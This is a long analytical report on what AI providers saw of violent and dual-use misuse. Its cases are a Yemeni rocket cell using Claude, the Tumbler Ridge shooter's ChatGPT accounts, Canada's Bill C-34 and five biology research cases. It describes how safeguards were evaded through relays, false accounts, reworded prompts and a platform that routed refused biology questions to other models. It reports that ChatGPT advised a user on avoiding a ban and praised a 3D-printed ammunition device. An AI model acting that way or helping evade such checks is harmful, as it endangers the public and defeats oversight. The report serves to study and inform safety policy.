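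The same cases also suggest limits on what a provider can see and stop. Anthropic saw the Yemeni cell because the cell chose Claude, and it would have seen nothing of a group that used an open-weight model from the start. The Russian drone team planned for its weapon to carry its own model. Anthropic saw only part of the Yemeni cell's work, and the cell already had its offline tools by the time Anthropic acted. Publishing the case may also teach other groups to avoid Claude or to describe a failed rocket as something else.

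Luck is only part of the explanation, because Anthropic was already looking for weapons work when it found the cell, and groups with their own expertise still thought Claude was worth the risk of exposure. But Anthropic's six cases aren't enough to estimate how common such work is, because nobody knows how many groups it missed. All six came from countries whose governments or armed groups are at odds with the United States. In one, labelled GTG-17001, a Chinese user working on a defence against torpedoes posed as an American defence manufacturer, presumably because that looked less suspicious.

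Passing the information on also depends on the company's relations with governments. The Pentagon had suspended work with Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Mint's *Anthropic says Iran, Russia used Claude for weapons research*. Anthropic was therefore in a dispute with one of the institutions most interested in the rocket cell, though this doesn't mean the company withheld anything from the US government. Anthropic has not named the partners it told about the cell or said what they did.

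### How others responded

Anthropic did not say who the users were. AP connected them with the Houthis because the movement controls the territory. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told AP it was "unreasonable and illogical" that the group would rely on open sources to develop weapons, and said its forces had their own production capabilities. He has an interest in denying this, and his denial doesn't explain the accounts or settle whether the cell worked for the movement's armed forces or for itself.

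Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, doubted that the most ambitious of the three programmes could succeed. He told AP that the Houthis might be asking Claude about hypersonic missiles but had nowhere near the production or technical capabilities to build them. They already have Iranian anti-ship missiles that can adjust their course in flight, and he thought they were probably trying to depend less on Iranian shipments. If he is right, Claude was helping the cell develop locally a capability the Houthis could already import. That is a smaller gain than a new weapon, but it would make seizures at sea less effective.

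Adam Baron, who studies Yemen at the think tank New America, warned against underestimating the Houthis. He told AP that their "institutional tech savvy" was deepening, and counted their use of Claude as one sign of it. Baron and Ball could both be right, since a group can be good at software and still lack a factory.

In November, Overton (2026) argued in *Anthropic's prospectus*, written for the research group Action on Armed Violence, that the company's own prospectus shows the limits of AI safeguards and human oversight, with troubling implications for warfare.

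Some press coverage went well beyond the evidence. The Polish broadcaster RMF24, in *Atakowali w sandałach, dziś używają AI*, repeated a Daily Mail claim that the Houthis had learned from Claude how to build long-range missiles that correct their own course. Anthropic reported one rocket test, which failed. The same article described missile strikes on Riyadh airport in October that killed 14 people and injured more than 300, but acknowledged it was unclear whether the Houthis had used Claude for them.

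Anthropic's records alone can't settle that question, because they end at the ban. Investigators who recovered a missile's computer might be able to compare its software with the code Claude wrote for the cell, if the computer survived the impact and Anthropic had kept the code. Anthropic has published no code from the Yemeni case, so outsiders would need the company's logs to check, as in its hacking cases.

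## Violent attackers who had talked to a chatbot

In the best documented case of a violent attacker who had talked to a chatbot, OpenAI closed the attacker's account about eight months before the attack, after some of its staff urged it to tell the police. Even so, these are the cases where a provider should be able to do least. Someone planning a shooting needs much less help than the rocket cell in Yemen, which kept returning to Claude because its rocket needed more engineering. The shooting also happens where no AI provider can see it.

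On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an educator, injured dozens of people and shot herself.

### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February. According to O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police because it did not see "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

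The company gave two more reasons in a statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). It said that unannounced police visits can distress the account holder and that reporting people raises privacy concerns.

Some employees disagreed with the decision at the time, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. They thought Van Rootselaar might act on the gun violence she had described over several days. At a meeting that summer, staff used about ten cases to work out when OpenAI should contact the police. The investigations team wanted to report far more than the 15 to 30 users the company typically reported each year, while the legal team argued for more privacy.

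According to the Journal, OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. The company did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played an attack on his own school for hours and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees knew of no violence by him since. His conversations sound at least as alarming as what OpenAI has confirmed about Van Rootselaar's, which shows that a transcript can be a poor predictor of an attack.

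The details OpenAI has confirmed about this first account are warning signs, which tell the company something about the user, rather than advice the user could act on. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) adds that she had discussed a mass shooting at a well-known shopping mall with herself as the attacker, and afterwards claimed the scenario was not real. If that is right, her chats included a place and an attacker, but nobody has published a date from them. She eventually attacked somewhere else, so a warning to the mall would have protected nobody, but a report about her could have been useful whichever target she chose.

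### The second account

Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary admits that the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. It then shared the account with the police.

According to Mother Jones, she used the second account until the day of the attack, and this time ChatGPT gave her advice. It refused some requests but answered when she repeated or reworded them. It also told her how to avoid another ban. She discussed weapons, asked for stories about mass killers who resembled her, and on the last day asked about the timing of earlier school shootings. A second Mother Jones report in November, described in CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026), says that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and suggested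 improvements.

These details are less certain than the ban. Mother Jones relies on three anonymous sources and on chat material its reporter reviewed, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) should be able to check these details, since it says every company it asked for data has complied. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the inquest will examine AI's role.

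The magazine's sources say that details of the shooting suggest she used some tactics she had discussed with ChatGPT, though this does not show that she learned them there. OpenAI denies the allegations in the lawsuits by victims and their families.

The ban achieved little. Van Rootselaar did not depend on ChatGPT to carry out an attack, and she was soon using it again with a second account. She also learned from the ban that somebody had noticed her activity. If OpenAI had linked the two accounts, it would have had up to eight months of further evidence and a much stronger reason to call the police, because a user who returns to the same subject after a ban is probably not just curious.

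### What other people already knew

Others besides OpenAI also had warning signs. Police had visited Van Rootselaar's home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs, according to an earlier investigation by Mother Jones (2026). They had also taken guns from the home at one point and later returned them, though she used other guns in the attack. She had been hospitalized against her will and had left school several years earlier.

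She had also used Roblox, a platform where users build and share games, to make one in which players shot people in a mall. Roblox told Reuters that the game had received seven visits and that the company removed her account the day after the attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*.

This history makes it hard to say what a report in June 2025 would have changed. The police could have combined the conversations with what they already knew about her guns, her illness and her home, none of which OpenAI could see. But they had already intervened in that household more than once without preventing the attack. Specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a particular person is likely to attack, told Mother Jones that many mass shootings followed a failure to share pieces of information like these.

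### Attackers whose chats came to light afterwards

In other cases, the public learned of the conversations only after the attack. In January 2025 a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He had used ChatGPT for feedback on explosives and on avoiding surveillance. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

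OpenAI's statement is a partial defence. If the information was easy to find elsewhere, the uplift (how much more he achieved with AI help than without it) may have been small. But the warnings went only to the man planning the attack, who had no reason to pass them on.

A gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in April 2025. The Tallahassee television station WCTV obtained the accused man's ChatGPT conversations from a state prosecutor's office. He had written about suicide and asked what happens to school shooters in court. About three minutes before the shooting began, he asked a practical question about his gun, and ChatGPT answered it. OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the attack and gave the information to the police.

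No human reviewer could have acted on that last question in three minutes. An automatic refusal could have withheld the answer, though he already had the gun and was about to use it. OpenAI had more time to act on the earlier conversations, but many people who write about suicide never hurt anyone else.

In May 2025 a third attacker, a boy in Finland, stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school. CNN, citing court documents, reported that he had spent nearly four months preparing with ChatGPT, making hundreds of queries, including some for research on mass killings. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the case, so it is unclear whether its filters flagged any of his queries.

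When someone uses a chatbot for advice, the provider never sees the attack but may see the intention months ahead. A reader of the Finnish boy's queries would have had far more time to act than Anthropic had with some of the break-ins that Claude carried out. However, a provider can see what someone is doing from the commands an agent runs, whereas a user who talks about violence may be planning an attack, writing a story or just in a bad mood.

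### Refuse, ban, warn or refer

A provider that sees signs of violence has four main responses, and it can combine them.

| Response | Who learns of the danger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | Only the user | The user can reword the question or ask elsewhere |
| Close the account | Only the user | The user can open another, and the provider may lose track of him |
| Warn the user, a relative or the target | Whoever receives the warning | The user may ignore it, and the provider may not know who else to contact |
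| Refer the case to the police | The police | Many reports will concern people who would never have attacked anyone |

Refusing and banning protect the company's service more than they protect other people. A Canadian law-enforcement source told Mother Jones that OpenAI's ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk, and that the user could go to another chatbot. This criticism is harsh, since withholding advice also has value, but people outside the company are alerted only if it issues a warning or makes a referral.

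Referral is most useful when the user names a victim the police can find, because they then know whom to protect. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину* describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT in detail how he wanted to abduct and kill his former girlfriend. The article relays an account of court documents by the German newspaper Bild. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the company told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Florida. The court put him on probation for eight years and barred him from contacting her or owning a gun. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her.

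### Why most alarms would be false

Attackers are very rare among a chatbot's users, so even an accurate filter mostly flags other people. As an invented example, suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them will attack somebody within a year. A filter flags 90 of those 100, but also one in a thousand of the other users, perhaps because they are writing a thriller, studying past attacks or venting their anger. The flagged group then contains 90 future attackers and about 100,000 other people.

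Human reviewers read the flagged conversations. If they refer nine in ten of the attackers and one in a hundred of the others to the police, the police receive 81 correct reports and about 1,000 mistaken ones, so about 7.5 per cent are correct. A company with a stricter rule might refer only half of the flagged attackers and one in a thousand of the others. The police then receive 45 correct reports and about 100 mistaken ones, so 31 per cent are correct. But 55 of the 100 attackers go unreported, compared with 19 under the looser rule.

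The company's costs would be modest. At ten minutes a conversation, reading all the flags would take about 16,700 hours, a year's work for nine or ten people. Most of the burden would fall on the police, who would have to look into the reports, and on the people they visit by mistake. Some of those people may be suicidal or ill and may benefit from a visit, but it may frighten or endanger others.

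Michael German, a former FBI agent who campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that the police have often failed to respond properly to reports. A company can reduce false alarms by hiring better reviewers, but it can do little about how the police respond.

### How OpenAI changed its rules

In August 2025, two months after banning Van Rootselaar's first account, OpenAI published a summary of its policy. Reviewers could refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The company was not referring users who threatened only to harm themselves, because the conversations were private.

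OpenAI loosened its referral criteria some months before O'Leary wrote her letter, after consulting specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. It now accepts that a user may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, the means and the timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it found the account today. She also promised that the company would get better at detecting banned users who return and would regularly check the thresholds of its automated systems.

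OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. The Wall Street Journal's figure of 15 to 30 a year is a rough baseline. Two hundred a quarter is 800 a year, about 27 to 53 times the Journal's figure, although the two figures may not count the same kinds of case. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company didn't break the number down. Without knowing how many reports led the police to a real danger, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is now catching more attackers or just reporting more people. The company plans to publish regular reports from early 2027.

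On 30 October, OpenAI also announced changes to ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. When recent chats show warning signs of violence, it will be more careful with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI is working on automated ways to step in earlier when a user fixates on violence, including ending the conversation. Ending a chat stops the advice, but the company may then be unable to see what the user does next, as happened when it banned the account.

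### Canada's proposed law

Canadian ministers met OpenAI executives in Ottawa on 24 February, two weeks after the shooting. OpenAI promised the Canadian police direct points of contact. The AI minister's office later said that the company had also reviewed past cases, but that it was too early to call its measures sufficient, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, is reviewing OpenAI's practices.

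The federal government also proposed Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers AI chatbots as well as social media. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a chatbot company to do three things that bear on violence:

1. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person can respond.
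2. The company must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot will encourage violence.
3. The company must publish a safety plan that describes its criteria, "if any", for telling the police about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. It must also tell the new regulator how many such reports it made, to which police forces and in what circumstances.

None of these provisions requires a company to call the police, and the words "if any" allow a company to have no criteria at all. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the regulator would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP.

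The first rule probably would not have changed much in Van Rootselaar's case. It applies when a user expresses an intention to kill or injure, and she claimed that her scenario was not real. Even if ChatGPT had interrupted her, she could have ignored the crisis service. The second rule fits her second account better, if Mother Jones described that account accurately.

### Should the law require a report?

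The main argument for a legal duty is that usually only the AI company can read a chat, whereas a friend or a stranger can report a disturbing post on social media. The company also decides when to tell the police, and outsiders can't examine its reasons. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, asks who sets the threshold, who checks it and what happens to a warning that falls just below it. Tracy Vaillancourt, a specialist in youth violence at the University of Ottawa, told Reuters that OpenAI's failure to refer Van Rootselaar was "a missed opportunity", though she acknowledged that protecting privacy is difficult.

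Opponents worry that a company facing a penalty for every missed attacker would probably report anyone who looked remotely suspicious, as in the looser version of the invented example. Bruno, who supports regulation, thinks that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned against turning AI companies into a "private surveillance wing of law enforcement". People with violent thoughts might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could direct them to help.

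Bill C-34's rule on crisis services requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service, but does not require the company to send the conversation there. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* goes beyond the bill's text when it argues that the rule would expose users to police review because the police might count as such a service. Its concern about the safety plan is more reasonable, since a company that has to publish its criteria for calling the police may feel pressure to call them more often.

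A duty to report would also miss conversations the company doesn't read. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI has more than nine million users on business plans, whose conversations it normally doesn't read. One threat assessment specialist said most of the half-dozen chatbot cases he had seen involved possible violence in corporate workplaces. Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer has no provider to report him.

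One compromise would be to require companies to investigate serious warnings and record their reasons when they don't call the police, and to let a regulator inspect a sample of those decisions. Companies could still use judgement in cases like the Texas teenager's, but the inspections would expose a company that routinely ignored its own staff. Bill C-34 already requires some of the information a regulator would need, but it covers the reports a company made, not cases like Van Rootselaar's, which the company decided not to report.

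British Columbia also sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that the company should have alerted the police. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). After her party lost a provincial election, Sharma urged the incoming government in November to continue the lawsuit.

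Bill C-34 was still before Parliament in early December. Marc Miller, the federal culture minister, told reporters he was open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. Opposition members had questioned him mainly about the risk of censorship, but Parliament could still add a duty to report.

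## Biological research planned with AI and done in a laboratory

OpenAI's staff worried about Van Rootselaar because of what she wrote about violence. Scientists whose work could help someone make a biological weapon rarely write anything so alarming, because the same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a drug. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for such research. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before. Anthropic withholds the researchers' names, institutions and countries. It calls them working scientists and doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

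### Why providers restrict answers

A biologist who plans an experiment with AI usually still carries it out by hand, over weeks or months, in a laboratory that the provider can't see. The step that could produce something dangerous never passes through the provider's systems, so the first of the four conditions fails. When a hacker uses an agent, the provider can wait for a command aimed at somebody else's server before it steps in. In biology, the provider controls nothing after its answer, so it has to decide whether to answer when nobody has yet done anything wrong.

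Anthropic's biological safety classifier is meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company's tests showed that models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user do dangerous research, so it placed fewer restrictions on them. Anthropic no longer gives that assurance about the abilities of its newest models. On Fable 5, it restricts a wide range of dual-use research, which can serve good or harmful ends.

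A filter on a subject burdens everyone who works on it, and most people who study dangerous viruses want to prevent disease. An anonymous biologist complained in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that rules like those on Fable 5 at its release would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The complaint is a guest post on a sponsored blog, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that some scientists also fear tighter limits could hold back drug discovery.

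### A platform that sent blocked requests to another model

In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, which can help scientists develop vaccines but can also make a virus more harmful. The application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange linked to the request.

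The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid its origin by routing traffic through American servers, and it reached Claude through a service with zero data retention. But its developers also used Claude to help build the platform, through resellers and false accounts that zero retention didn't cover. Anthropic presumably learned much of what it knows from the records of that use.

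When Claude refused a sensitive request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered. Blocking a request therefore has a drawback for the provider, which can no longer see what the user wants to know once the question goes elsewhere.

Anthropic banned the accounts in May, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists kept using Claude through partners with zero data retention. A delay of a few days makes almost no difference to a research programme that can last for years.

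The developer also made the platform better at avoiding Claude's refusals by sending biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if any question Claude normally rejects reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer described the job as reducing excessive refusals. Although this software work passed through Anthropic, the harm was still hard to recognise because many honest developers want fewer refusals.

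The research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results, which emphasised that the altered virus had lost functions rather than gained them. Anthropic infers that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal, but reports no evidence from the laboratory.

### Bird flu research on Claude's weakest models

Another researcher, working outside the United States, spent several weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude and exchanged thousands of messages with it. The virus has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but it doesn't yet spread efficiently between people. The planned work could have produced a strain with greater potential to cause a pandemic, but it could also have helped scientists recognise such a strain early if one emerged naturally. Claude helped design the studies, analyse data, decide which experiments to do first and write up the research.

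Anthropic says its classifiers reliably block exchanges on this subject on its more capable models, so all of them took place on Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class. It estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical and much less valuable than a stronger model's would have been. Nobody outside the company has checked this estimate, though it fits the results of Anthropic's tests of models from 2025.

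Anthropic also saw more of the work because the weaker models answered the researcher instead of refusing. The conversations showed that the plan was at a very early stage, and the labels on the researcher's genetic data suggested that the group probably had physical samples of the virus. Anthropic could not have learned this from the grant application that it blocked, unless the applicants had chosen to mention it. But a provider can justify letting a weak model answer questions on such a subject only if the model adds little to what users can already do, and it has to judge this before it knows who is asking.

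### Research that the classifier allowed

In a third case, Claude took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The customer used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than the bird flu researcher used. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the design of the experiments, the statistical plan and the backup plans. The classifier allowed the request because the application focused on weakening the virus. The same knowledge could help someone who wanted to keep the virus dangerous or make it more dangerous.

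The account behind the application was a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced the account's logins to servers also used by a group of accounts it had already banned. A relay makes the provider's records harder to interpret because one account mixes the work of many people. Banning the account cuts off all the customers without identifying any of them. The customer already had the application before a reviewer could have read it.

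The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, which don't spread from person to person. One used Claude to build a catalogue of substances from venomous animals and to build software that generated and improved variants of them. The stated goal was new painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered substances that can paralyse. The other redesigned several toxins on a computer for a national research programme. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep descriptions of some of the toxins and proteins vague.

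The classifier was designed to cover known weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds, so it let most of their work through. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from countries where it isn't available. Applying that rule is much easier than judging the purpose of the research, and the company could enforce it without proving that anyone had done anything dangerous.

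| Subject | What Claude was used for | Classifier's response | What Anthropic learned of the laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Grant application, later editing | Blocked the application, but editing continued later | Written results suggest the work had begun |
| Bird flu | Planning, data analysis, writing | Confined the work to the weakest models | Early plans, with probable access to the virus |
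| Smallpox family | Complete grant application | Allowed it | Plans for work in a secure laboratory |
| Venoms | Catalogue and design software | Mostly allowed it | None reported |
| Toxins | Redesign by computer, progress reports | Mostly allowed it | None reported |

Most of the scientists had received answers before Anthropic blocked their accounts, but press coverage could give the impression that the company had stopped all of this. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, for example, said the company had "blocked" the scientists. CBS News also reported that the five cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic's report makes that remark about controlled tests of its models.

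### Was any of this weapons research?

The five cases do not show that any of the researchers worked on a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the available information is not enough to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He said the pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Ties to a military institute are not proof either, since the US military also pays for research on infections that threaten its troops. To judge a case, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, the institution, its funding, and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme.

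The researchers' efforts to hide are also ambiguous. Koblentz said they could indicate a secret programme or could equally come from scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert told Gounder anonymously that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe. This is a serious objection to reading much into the false accounts, because Anthropic bars whole countries from Claude and any scientist there who wants to use it has to conceal something.

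Anthropic's reply cites Biopreparat, the Soviet programme to develop biological weapons, but this example makes the problem harder. Most of the programme's thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because nobody had told them its overall aim. A scientist can therefore sincerely tell Claude that his research is peaceful and still be contributing to a weapon. A hired security tester can show a contract to prove he has permission, but no document from a biologist could establish what his institute will do with the results.

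Anthropic claims that state institutions it considers adversarial do significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls to use Claude for that research. It does not claim that Claude is now helping to create an imminent biological threat. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with such institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not say how many of the others it considered worrying.

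### Checking the user as well as the question

Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone cannot allow good uses and stop bad ones, because they cannot detect what a researcher intends. It wants to add signs from the account and the institution that the user is legitimate, stored records that investigators can search for misuse, and trusted-user programmes. In these programmes, the provider blocks its model's most sensitive abilities by default and opens them to people it has checked. The company says other AI developers have taken similar steps.

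Under a trusted-access programme, the provider decides based on who is asking rather than what they ask. This suits biology because the provider can't watch the experiment but can find out who runs the laboratory. A university has staff, publications and safety committees that an outsider can look up. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Google DeepMind will look to give the lab trusted access to its most advanced Gemini models.

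The five researchers would probably all have failed the check, but because of where they worked rather than what they were doing. In a programme of this kind, the provider decides whom to trust by their institution. If it chose the institutions badly, it would give its strongest model to the people it meant to exclude. The programme would also make access harder for honest scientists without a well-known employer, such as students or the staff of a small company. Resellers are another problem, because the provider has checked only the person who opened the account.

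From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without checks that could have stopped even a low-level attacker. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests.

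Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate safety testing. The search is a good argument for keeping records, since nobody could have estimated the damage without them. But it came up to 11 months late and could not undo the answers already given.

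Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding the five cases and making them public, but pointed out that it had acted voluntarily. According to Gounder, who quotes him, no US law required the company to build the classifier or publish the report. A competitor that did neither would attract the requests Anthropic refused, as happened with the chikungunya platform. A researcher could also use an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks.

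### How much does the advice add?

The case for restricting answers depends on how much they help. Some experts who test chatbots for AI companies are alarmed by what they have seen. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn’t thought to ask it", according to SFist. The companies reply that such answers reflect public information and don't enable harm in the real world. Relman is an expert, and a beginner given the same answers would still have to make the experiment work.

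Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory (an LLM is a large language model). The trial ran as follows:

1. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience, and divided them into two groups at random.
2. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.
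3. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but none involved a dangerous virus.
4. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI. Nobody taught them the laboratory work.
5. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group had produced them.

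The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks, and AI made no detectable difference.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

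The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance across all participants (p = 0.059) but met it among those who attended regularly (p = 0.025). People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For example, if 20 per cent of beginners would succeed with the internet alone, the best estimate for those with AI is about 28 per cent, with a plausible range of 15 to 52 per cent. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it's weaker evidence than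 the comparison they had planned.

The trial was also too small for such low success rates. Its planners expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore provides stronger evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners than against a moderate one.

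Other limits could make the result too high or too low as an estimate of what a beginner could do with AI. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and some tasks were simpler than the real work, so a beginner working alone would face more obstacles than the participants did. But some participants hardly used the AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed it a picture. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that an advanced model could do.

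How the participants used AI may matter to a provider as much as whether they succeeded. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over the 37 sessions a typical participant attended. Most also uploaded images for the AI to analyse, possibly including pictures of their own experiments. A beginner who needs this much help shows the provider much of the laboratory work, just as the Yemeni rocket cell revealed its work when it asked about its failed test. The provider would have hundreds of chances to recognise the project and close the account while the user still needed it.

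Providers have much less to notice when an expert uses AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that specialists gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, since they already have the basic skills. The customer who wanted a grant application needed Claude for only an hour. An expert who leaves after a few answers is therefore a greater concern than someone who depends heavily on the provider, because the expert is more likely to succeed in doing harm. Hong's trial provides no evidence on how much AI helps experts.

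### What newer models may change

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. They worked with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND, and found that the models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, had already said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

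Until then, the usual explanation for the result was that biology requires tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire only through hands-on work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation. But if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, better models could remove that part even if people gained no hands-on skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio and draw on their own laboratory experience, so their argument is informed opinion rather than measurement.

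Beginners already gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28 per cent and leading experts 22 per cent, but recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. The novices evidently missed much of what the models could have told them, because they asked poor questions or didn't trust good answers. They may miss less as they get used to AI.

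AISI has also reported larger gains in the laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and that it tested the plans in a real laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. These findings don't necessarily contradict Hong and colleagues, because writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out alone.

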